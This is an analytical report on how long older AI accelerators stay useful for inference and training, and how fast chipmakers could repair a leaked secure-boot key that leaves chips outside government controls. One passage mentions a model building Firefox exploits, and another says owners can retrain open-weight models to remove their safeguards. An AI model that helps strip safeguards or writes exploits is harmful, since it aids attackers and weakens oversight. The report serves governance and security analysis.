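SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark, on about 1,000 chips. For the February 2026 edition, Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on H100s and on Blackwell racks. To make the comparison fair, they ran the H100s with separate pools of chips for reading prompts and generating output, the model's experts spread over several servers, and a method that drafts several tokens ahead. Nvidia provided access to the hardware, and its engineers helped tune both generations.

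A second benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, came out in June. Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the results for Nvidia's chips. Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia, according to the news site Forkast, so the choice of workload may favor Nvidia's newest product. For comparison, The Decoder's *AI inference benchmark* covers a 2024 test with an older dense model, Llama 2 70B.

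| Work | New chip | Old chip | New chip's lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 70 billion parameters | Blackwell | H100 | Up to 4× | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek R1 at 75 tokens per second per user | GB200 rack | H100 | Up to 55× | Patel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1 at 116 tokens per second per user | GB300 rack | H100 | Up to 100× | Patel and colleagues |
| Coding agents | GB300 rack | H200 | 41× | Wccftech |

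The 100-fold lead is real, but it was measured under unusual conditions. At 116 tokens per second per user, an H100 system is close to its maximum speed and can serve very few people at once, so almost any newer system will look far better. The comparison also uses 4-bit numbers on the GB300 but 8-bit numbers on the H100. With 8-bit numbers on both, the lead is 65-fold.

Blackwell's lead over the H100 is much smaller at slower speeds. Patel and colleagues also compared tokens per dollar, counting the full cost of owning each system. Blackwell produced 65 times as many tokens per dollar at 116 tokens per second, but 9.7 times as many at 40. A typical company selling access to R1 ran it at around 35 tokens per second, so a tenfold gap is probably a better guide to ordinary chatbot use. The gap is smaller still for anyone who has already paid for their H100s.

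The gap was also smaller for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model (anyone can download its parameters and run it) that fits on a single 80 GB chip. AMD's MI355X, a rival to Blackwell, produced a little over twice the output of the H100 and H200 at the same speed per user, and the B200 did better still.

In February, each GB200 in a 72-chip rack wrote almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130, because eight chips could handle so few simultaneous requests. In agent sessions, the racks seem to keep an advantage at high speeds. In a more recent *InferenceX* test by SemiAnalysis, using GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, a GB300 in a rack handled about 16,200 tokens per second at 148 tokens per second per user, while a B300 in an eight-chip server handled about 9,900.

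Hopper may fall a little further behind even without new hardware, because software for newer chips is still improving. In the InferenceX tests, the GB200's top output rose by 20% in just over a month. The H200's single-server results on R1 hadn't changed in four months, because its software was already close to the chip's limit.

A large stock of old chips can still be dangerous. An H200 can serve 1.4 coding agents at once in the AgentPerf test, compared with 57.5 for a GB300. A million H200s could therefore run 1.4 million agents at once, at a speed a commercial customer would accept.

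### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that tries to reduce these differences to a single number per chip. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by operations per second. It does so because inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

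The index works roughly like this:

1. Fix a workload that resembles what AI agents do, so that every chip faces the same work.
2. Estimate how much of that work each system could do per chip, given its arithmetic, memory and links. The estimate has to balance the number of requests at once, the speed of each answer and the total output.
3. Divide by the result for a GB300 in a 72-chip rack. The score is in GB300-equivalents.

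Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this measure, though it can do only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. If the GB300 scores 1, the H100 therefore scores 0.04. A B300 in an eight-chip server uses the same silicon as the GB300, but the GB300 has 1.9 times its capacity, so the B300 scores about 0.53, roughly 13 times the H100's score. Judging by its arithmetic and bandwidth, an A100 should have 30% to 60% of an H100's capacity, or a score of about 0.01 to 0.02.

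The 25-fold figure comes from a model of the chips' performance, but it is in the same range as the benchmarks. The simple calculation for Llama 3.1 70B shows how such a gap can arise. A B200 has little more than twice the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but its calculated total output was 14 times the H100's because its memory had room for many more conversations.

If most of the world's inference is agent work on very large models, H100-equivalents greatly overstate what old chips contribute. For other work, they understate it. In November 2026 customers paid about 3.7 times as much for a B300 as for an H100. That ratio would very likely have been higher if all of them needed the kind of work on which a B300 is 13 times as good.

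### Ornn's case for the A100

Ornn, which sells price data, argued in September 2026 that open-weight models can keep old GPUs useful for years. Its analysts took published measurements of how fast each chip runs a model and divided the chip's hourly rent by the number of tokens it can write in an hour. These are the results for a chip that is always busy:

| Cost per million output tokens | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
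|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (uses 5.1 billion parameters per token) | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |

The A100 was the cheapest of the four on gpt-oss-120b. It was still the cheapest in a more realistic case with some idle capacity, at $0.29 compared with $0.64 for the H100 and $0.47 for the B200. This is plausible because the model fits on one chip and needs little arithmetic, so the A100's main weaknesses hardly matter.

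The size of the A100's advantage looks doubtful, though, because the two chips were tested on different setups and the A100's figure for the dense model is an estimate. An H100 rented for a little over twice as much as an A100 at the time, and Ornn's cost per token for the H100 is also a little over twice as high, so the two chips must have generated about the same number of tokens per hour. But the H100 has 1.7 times the bandwidth. If it also generated tokens 1.7 times as fast, the A100 would still be cheaper, but only by about a quarter.

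Ornn argues that long-running agents, overnight tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones) can tolerate slow answers, so they can run on whatever hardware is cheapest. This is a general argument, and Ornn doesn't claim that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rentals. The argument seems right for overnight tests, but agents are a harder case because an agent that can tolerate slow answers still fills up the memory with its notes.

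### What owners use old chips for

Google may have the oldest accelerators still in heavy use. In 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, said its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilized. Google hasn't said how many of these chips are left or what work they do. It designs the chips and writes their software itself, so it can support them for as long as it likes.

A100s are common in clouds and in academic supercomputers such as Delta and Italy's Leonardo. Researchers often work with models small enough to fit on one chip or server, and much commercial work can also be done with small models. A company doesn't need a model with 700 billion parameters to sort customer emails, transcribe recordings or search its documents, and it doesn't need fast answers if the job can run overnight.

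Old chips can also handle one phase of a larger job. A B300 has about seven times the A100's 8-bit arithmetic but only four times its bandwidth, so the A100 is less far behind at generating answers, which depends mainly on bandwidth, than at processing prompts, which depends mainly on arithmetic. In 2023, Microsoft researchers proposed a system in which H100s process the prompts and A100s generate the answers. The H100s have to send the A100s the intermediate results for each prompt, called the key-value cache. For R1, Patel and colleagues put the cache at about 500 MB for a prompt of 8,192 tokens, which would take 0.4 seconds to send over an ordinary 10-gigabit network.

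An owner with only old chips can also use separate pools for reading prompts and writing answers. In the InferenceX tests of R1 on Nvidia's chips, separate pools did better than mixed ones at almost every speed, because new prompts no longer interrupted answers already under way.

The most worrying uses may need very few chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. In 4-bit form GLM 5.3 takes up about 372 GB, so a single server with eight A100s has enough memory for it. That server would take much longer than a GB300 rack, and somebody might have to adapt the software first, but an attacker who needs only one exploit can wait.

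### Would losing software support stop a determined owner?

Nvidia eventually drops old chips from new versions of CUDA, sometimes before cloud companies withdraw them and sometimes after.

| Chip | Released | Azure withdrew it | Nvidia dropped it from CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | August–September 2023 | December 2022 (CUDA 12) |
| P100 | 2016 | August–September 2023 | August 2025 (CUDA 13) |
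| V100 | 2017 | September 2025 | August 2025 (CUDA 13) |

Nvidia supported each of these chips for eight or nine years. If it treats later generations the same way, it will stop supporting the A100 in about 2028 or 2029 and the H100 in about 2030 or 2031.

Accelerators keep working after software support ends. CUDA 12 still works on a V100, and so do programs built with it. Google Cloud kept renting out P100s for 13 months after CUDA 13 dropped support for them. Cao and colleagues served language models on second-hand V100s for a year, which shows that a small team can keep unsupported chips useful without a cloud company's resources.

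The main difficulty is running new models, because some depend on routines that their developers wrote only for recent chips. DeepSeek's published code for fast matrix arithmetic and for reading the key-value cache (a model's stored data about earlier text) targets Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for a central step in language models, needs an A100 or newer. The owner of an older chip has to use slower general-purpose code or pay someone to write a replacement.

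An owner who stopped updating altogether would also miss some large gains. Multi-token prediction, one of the methods in the InferenceX tests, lets a model draft several tokens and check them in one pass, so it fetches its parameters less often. In one R1 test it cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.25 to $0.06, and it helped on every chip Patel and colleagues tried. However, the main inference programs are open source, so an owner can adapt such methods without Nvidia's help.

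AI is also making this kind of work cheaper. When a new version of an inference program comes out, Patel and colleagues have Claude Code read the changes and find good settings for each chip. They say it works quite well, though not perfectly. Writing fast code for an unsupported chip is harder than finding settings, but a government or a large company could easily pay for a few engineers with AI agents to do it, and everyone else with the same chips could then use the result.

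Loss of support would deter ordinary customers, who can rent newer chips, much more than an owner who cannot legally replace theirs. That owner would probably run new models later and less efficiently than everyone else.

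## Could an old generation still train powerful models?

Developers have usually stopped using a chip design for the world's largest training runs about four years after its release, but the chips can still train powerful models. A few percent of the Hoppers Nvidia has sold could repeat the largest training run on public record, and each year better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

### How long chips have stayed at the frontier

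The best data on frontier lifespans come from Epoch AI. Its researchers defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at publication. They matched 149 such models to 14 commercial chip designs, and counted each design's lifespan as ending when the last frontier model trained on it was published.

Epoch AI excluded chip designs that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because a design still in use has no end date yet. It chose that cutoff because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier runs on the same modern design lasted seven months or less. The five remaining designs from the V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but developers hadn't yet settled on a few standard chips, and each of those designs trained only about two frontier models.

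Five designs are a very small sample. Excluding designs still in use also lowers the estimate, because long-lived designs are more likely to still be in use. Epoch AI couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 of the 88 frontier models it checked. It determined that 15 of those wouldn't affect any design's lifespan, but the other nine could. Using publication dates raises the estimate, since developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

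Hopper's full lifespan is not yet known. xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus cluster of H100s and H200s and published it in July 2025, so Hopper lasted at least about three years. OpenAI published GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Nvidia's Eassa writes in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI trained and deployed it on systems including Hopper and GB200s, but doesn't specify which it used for training. The H100 is now over four years old, so a top-ten model trained on it and published in 2027 could break the 4.5-year record.

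We might not find out if someone trained a powerful model on an old generation, because most labs keep their training compute secret and some don't release all their models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November.

Training compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's capability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 models to have done so by the start of 2027. A Claude model could therefore be among the most capable in the world and miss the top ten by compute,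 so the frontier lifespan probably understates how long a chip can train leading models.

### Why chips leave frontier training before they leave service

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 625-fold over four years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year.

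To keep up with fivefold annual growth in training compute, a developer using the same chip design would need about 3.6 times as many chips every year, even with the longer runs (5 ÷ 1.4). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* After three years of 3.6-fold annual growth, it would have needed over 1.1 million A100s.

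Old chips also need more power for the same work. These are rough figures for the servers alone, before cooling:

| Chip | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| A100 | 2.6 |
| H100 | 1.3 |
| GB200 | 0.86 |

The first two rows use Nvidia's server ratings. The GB200 row comes from Epoch AI's estimate for the first part of xAI's Colossus 2, where about 110,000 GB200s provided 278,000 H100-equivalents on 239 megawatts.

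Linking more weak chips is harder still because failures become more frequent. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 460,000 A100s would have one about every four minutes. Meta's improved recovery method takes three minutes, which would leave less than a quarter of the time for useful work. The owner would need smaller restart groups, more spare machines or more reliable chips.

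The chips don't all have to be in one building, though. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes.

Colossus, for example, was still valuable after it stopped being xAI's main training site. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a stock market filing in May that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the time, SpaceX was renting out capacity at both Colossus and Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

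### How many old chips would a large run take?

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, averaged over the whole run. Large runs often manage around 40%. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. For a run of 5 × 10^26 operations:

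5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000 H100s

That is the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known according to Epoch AI's public summary. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

Someone has probably done a larger run by now, but no developer has disclosed one. If the fivefold yearly growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a large Anthropic model now due to start training in January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations (comment on a post by backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*).

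| Training run | Operations | H100s for 100 days | A100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 93,000 |
| Grok 4, the largest on record | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 460,000 |
| Nesov's guess for Anthropic in 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 430,000 | 1.4 million |
| Trend continued to December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.45 million | 4.6 million |

The training run in the Grok 4 row would take a few percent of all the Hoppers sold, and the run in the last row would take ten times as many. The A100 column is optimistic for the bigger runs because of the failures described above. An H100 owner could do better than the table by training partly in 8-bit floating point, which doubles the chip's peak speed but which the A100 doesn't support.

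Bringing 145,000 H100s together would be a big project. They would draw about 230 megawatts, including cooling. In Epoch AI's record of the largest data centers, no site had that much computing capacity until February 2025. By November 2026, the largest had ten times that capacity.

An owner with fewer chips can train for longer, up to a point. Methods and chips keep improving, so a very long run eventually produces a worse model than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Epoch AI's simple model puts the best length at 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) years, or about 8.6 months, assuming methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. An owner who can't buy new hardware has less reason to wait, because only the methods improve, so the best length rises to 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In that time, 44,000 H100s or 140,000 A100s could complete a training run the size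 of Grok 4's.

A government with an ungoverned stock of chips and no customers to serve might also find it easier to commit the whole stock to one training run. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half of its chips for three months, because it needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Such a government would still need chips for experiments.

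### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, by changing the model's design, choosing better data or adjusting the training procedure. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train last year and an equally capable one takes 3 × 10^25 this year, training methods have become three times as efficient.

Most estimates put the yearly gain between twofold and eightfold:

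- Epoch AI uses threefold, with a range of two to six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range, from a 2024 study.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. They got between fourfold and eightfold depending on how they fitted the data, with wide uncertainty.
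- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) arrives at only about 2.1-fold, compared with 2.8-fold in an earlier estimate for the same period.

The last paper also attributes 88% of the gains (measured in logarithms) to changes that help more as training runs get larger. Total efficiency rose about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, but changes that help equally at every size account for only about 2.6-fold of that. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at a small scale but makes a very large run four times as efficient. On this view, much of what looks like progress in methods came from developers using more compute, and an owner with a fixed stock of accelerators would see less of it.

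But recent progress at a roughly constant scale has been very fast. Training Grok 3 took over 10^26 operations in early 2025, and training far more capable Claude models in 2026 took less than 10^26. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and he expects AI to speed up algorithmic research further. According to backslashN, the Claude figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic didn't just shift computation to those stages. This is the best evidence available that a fixed stock of accelerators could train much better models over time, although it relies on one company's statement, which gives no exact figures.

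Outsiders had also been overestimating Anthropic's compute. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series, and Epoch AI had speculatively estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. The older studies rely on such estimates, so if the estimates are often too high, the studies may have misjudged the rate of progress too.

Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's pretraining results and warns that they don't reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Old chips should be relatively good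 at reinforcement learning because much of the work is inference.

The price of using AI has fallen even faster. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, since Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year. Smaller models and competition between sellers also contributed. The 13-fold figure therefore can't replace the estimates for training, but it suggests that a fixed stock of chips will be able to run more and more copies of a model with a given level of ability.

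### What a fixed stock could train later

Take a stock of 100,000 H100s that trains for 100 days. With today's methods it can do a run about 0.7 times the size of Grok 4's. The table shows how large a run it would take, with today's methods, to get the model that the stock could train later:

| Yearly gain in methods | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 Grok 4 runs | 5.5 | 22 |
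| Threefold | 2.1 | 19 | 170 |
| Sixfold | 4.1 | 150 | 5,400 |

Chip failures hardly matter here. At 1% a year, 95,000 of the chips would remain after five years.

The twofold row is the safest for planning. The bottom right figure assumes five years of progress at the top of Epoch AI's range, and some future methods may only work well in training runs much larger than this stock can support. Progress could also be faster than in any of these rows if AI does most of the research.

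The owner would also have to know the new methods. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, so companies evidently don't share everything. The final training run is also only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5 overall when experiments are included. The owner would have to run many such experiments to rediscover a method, unless it could copy a published recipe.

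### The case of DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pretraining took less than two months, and the whole run used about 2.8 million GPU-hours.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The formula above gives about 2.6 × 10^25 for GPT-4, eight times as many. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as GPT-4o, a later and better OpenAI model. Matching or beating GPT-4 with an eighth of the computation, 21 months after its release, implies that training efficiency improved more than threefold a year.

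Three engineering choices helped DeepSeek: a mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and software that kept the chips busy while data moved over the slow links. An owner of A100s could copy the mixture-of-experts design and probably much of the software.

At 40% utilization, about 3,100 A100s or about 7,600 V100s could do V3's pretraining in 100 days. The V100s would cost under half a million dollars at the bulk price of March 2026, but the servers and network would cost much more than the chips, and 40% is very optimistic for V100s. Still, V100s, which date from 2017, could probably train a model that was close to the best in the world in 2024.

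DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but its figures leave out earlier research and experiments. A group that bought that many H800s when Nvidia introduced them in 2023 wouldn't have known how to train V3 that year.

### Better software helps the leaders too

Developers with newer chips can use the same training methods as those with old ones. If better methods triple everyone's effective compute, the old stock is no closer to the leaders than before. The leaders also keep adding chips. If their largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a stock that matched them at first would have a fifth of their compute after one year and less than 1% after three. If the new methods work best at a large scale, the old stock falls behind even faster.

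The stock can still match the leaders' older models, but with a growing delay. Suppose it can match their largest run on the day the key leaks. After one year, the leaders have five times the compute and methods three times as good, so their best run is equivalent to 15 of the original runs. The stock can match that run only once methods alone have improved 15-fold, which happens 2.5 years after the leak (ln 15 ÷ ln 3).

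| Yearly gain in methods | Reaches the leaders' year-1 model | Year-2 model | Year-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | After 3.3 years | 6.6 | 10 |
| Threefold | After 2.5 years | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Sixfold | After 1.9 years | 3.8 | 5.7 |

If the leaders' largest runs only doubled each year, the threefold row would be 1.6, 3.3 and 4.9 years. This slower growth is plausible because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small runs. The leaders' new chips would still give them other advantages, such as letting them run more experiments and serve more customers.

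### Which dangers depend on relative position?

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods let more people reach a given capability (the access effect) but also let each developer get more from its compute (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. Pilz et al. want the leaders to use the time in between to warn governments and help build defenses.

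For some dangers, the performance effect matters more. A military rival, or a company racing to automate AI research, gains little from a model that its competitors had three years ago. An ungoverned generation would probably stop mattering for these purposes within a few years of the leak, as long as governed developers kept getting new chips.

The access effect matters more for dangers with a fixed threshold, such as a model that can guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen. The leaders' better models can help develop vaccines and detection, but these defenses take time to produce and someone has to pay for them. For this kind of danger, an old stock of chips becomes more threatening over time, until defenses catch up or the chips wear out.

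Hacking is somewhere in between. Defenders with better models can find and fix a flaw before attackers with a weaker model find it, so the danger depends partly on how the attackers' model compares with the defenders'. But many organizations install fixes late or never, and attackers can keep using an old model against them.

The ability to train also matters less if the owner can download a good enough model. In October 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. While the gap stays this small, an ungoverned stock of chips is dangerous mainly because its owner can run such models or retrain them slightly to remove their safeguards. That retraining takes far fewer chips than training from scratch. Training from scratch would matter much more if governments restricted open releases.

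backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, many more clusters are large enough.

Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He thinks Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10^26 operations. If Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26, and this year's methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, training an equally capable model would still take 10^26. Both inputs are guesses. A run of that size needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If methods improve threefold a year for another three years, about 1,100 H100s or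 3,400 A100s could do it in the same time.

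## How soon could repaired chips replace it in new sales?

The ungoverned stock would probably keep growing after the key leaks, although the calculations above treat it as fixed from that day. Nvidia can't switch to a repaired chip immediately, and customers would keep buying the existing one unless a government stopped them. If the next generation has the same key or the same faulty start-up code, its chips will add to the ungoverned stock too.

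### What a repair involves

If a thief has stolen the private key and the matching public key is stored in fuses, the manufacturer can write a replacement public key into new chips and sign their firmware with the new private key, without changing the chip design. It would also need to find out how the thief got the first key, or it could lose the second the same way.

A fault in start-up code built into the chip's physical pattern takes longer to repair because it requires new masks, the stencils for each layer of the chip. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. A flaw in the security processor may require a partial redesign and a full new set of masks.

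The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that fabricating an advanced chip takes 14 to 20 weeks, and that packaging and testing take about six more. The table combines those figures with rough estimates for the other steps.

| Months needed | New key in fuses | New start-up code | Redesigned security processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and check the repair | 0.5–1.5 | 1–3 | 6–12 |
| Make new masks | – | 0.5–1 | 1–2 |
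| Fabricate the chips | – | 1–4.5 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Package and test them | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Customers test them in servers | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Total | 2–4 | 5–12 | 14–24 |

Fabrication can take as little as a month if the factory has partly finished wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) that haven't yet reached the changed layer. Wafers already past that layer will carry the old code, and the manufacturer has to scrap them or sell the chips unrepaired.

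### Nvidia's mask change in 2024

Blackwell's production problems give some idea of how long new masks take. At the start of August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) described reports of a design flaw. Nvidia changed the masks to get more working chips from each wafer. Data Center Dynamics reports that Jensen Huang soon confirmed the change was complete and said it had required no functional changes.

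TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* gave expected dates of late October for the revised B200, December for mass production of the GB200, and the first quarter of 2025 for large deliveries to server makers. Those deliveries would come about four to seven months after Nvidia finished the mask change. SemiAnalysis reported rumors that Nvidia was redesigning the top few layers of wiring. Factories add those layers last, so Nvidia may have saved time by using partly finished wafers.

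Nvidia had an obvious reason to hurry, because the flaw limited how many chips it could sell. But this was not a security repair. A chip with a leaked key computes as well as before, and some customers might even prefer it and buy more before the repaired version arrives.

### Would the next generation have the same fault?

A manufacturer can protect the next generation from a stolen key by giving each generation its own key. It is unclear whether Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin have separate root keys. Start-up code is more likely than a key to carry over, along with any undiscovered flaws, because engineers tend to reuse code that works.

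Nvidia releases a new chip every 12 to 18 months, which makes it harder to catch such a flaw in time. Once the current generation has been on sale for a year, the masks for the next one may well exist, and Nvidia would then have to repair both designs.

A mid-generation update can include a repair only if the manufacturer changes the processor. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more memory, so it would probably have had any fault in the H100's start-up code. The B300 has a different logic die (the silicon that does the computing) from the B200, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia could have included new start-up code in it. The B300 first shipped in mid-2025 and made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by late that year.

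### Two earlier cases

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia and Apple among the companies that have failed to implement secure boot robustly. Each has had a flaw it could repair in new chips but not in chips already sold.

| | Nvidia Tegra X1, used in the Nintendo Switch | Apple A5 to A11, used in iPhones and iPads |
|---|---|---|
| Affected chips first on sale | 2015 | 2011 |
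| Public disclosure | April 2018 | September 2019 |
| First repaired units | By July 2018 | September 2018 (A12) |
| End of new system versions | Not yet, as of late 2025 | September 2023 for iPhones, September 2025 for iPads |

Repaired Switches appeared within about three months of the disclosure, which is too soon for a full new production run. A revised chip followed in August 2019. The original consoles were still getting system updates more than seven years after the disclosure.

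The flaw in Apple's chips lasted through seven numbered models. The A12, which went on sale a year before the flaw was disclosed, did not have it, but Apple launched an iPad with the older, affected A10 in September 2019 and sold an iPod with that chip until May 2022. Apple therefore kept selling affected chips for more than three and a half years after it first sold repaired ones.

Nvidia also keeps selling older designs in particular markets. It sold the H20, a much slower Hopper chip for China, until April 2025. Epoch AI expected it to sell H200s there in 2026, more than three years after the first Hoppers shipped. A repaired flagship chip would not end sales of the ungoverned generation if Nvidia kept making cheaper or restricted versions from the old masks.

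### A leak in the first year or the last

The A100 first shipped in June 2020 and was in its final months of sales by September 2023. Hopper first shipped in late 2022 and was still selling in late 2025. Each therefore had about three years of sales, spread very unevenly over that period.

Epoch AI's revenue and price estimates give a rough sales timeline for the H100 and H200, excluding the special versions for China. Customers had bought about 1% of the eventual total by January 2023, 25% by January 2024 and 90% by January 2025. The table shows how much of the generation would have been ungoverned if its key had leaked on each of those dates.

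| Key leaks in | Already sold | Sold before a six-month repair | Sold before a one-year repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1% | 13% | 25% |
| January 2024 | 25% | 57% | 90% |
| January 2025 | 90% | 95% | 100% |

(The six-month column assumes even sales within each year. Sales grew quickly during 2023, so 13% is probably too high.)

The speed of the repair matters most for a leak in the middle of the production run. If the leak had happened in January 2024, a repair in six months rather than a year would have kept a third of all H100s and H200s governed. For a leak in January 2025, a faster repair would have made little difference, and it would have mattered more whether Blackwell had the same fault. Blackwell went from its first shipments in late 2024 to nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-center compute revenue in the quarter ending April 2025. Without the fault, it would have replaced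 Hopper in most new sales before Nvidia could have repaired Hopper.

If Blackwell shared the fault, the leak would have come in the first year of a much larger generation. Nvidia had sold about 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, compared with about 1 million H100s in their first 15 months. An early leak is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, because first-year sales are now very large.

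### Could a government stop the sales?

A government could ban sales of the faulty chip until the repair is ready, but this would be expensive. H100s and H200s brought in roughly $78 billion in the year to January 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures. A six-month ban would have held up nearly $40 billion of that, although Nvidia could have made some of the sales later. During the Blackwell delay, an analyst told Fierce Sensors that Nvidia would "just keep selling Hopper class devices in the interim". Selling the older chip works when the new one has a production problem, but it wouldn't help if both had the same leaked key.

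A narrower ban seems more likely. A government could let trusted domestic companies keep buying the chip while blocking exports to countries where it relied on the controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, suggests offering chip companies access to export markets if they add specific security features. Access to those markets would also give Nvidia a commercial reason to repair a leaked key quickly.

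Another option is to put the controls outside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. That is slower than most of the repairs in the first table, so it would do little for new sales unless someone had already designed the enclosure. But it could make chips already sold governable again, at least where the owners cooperate.

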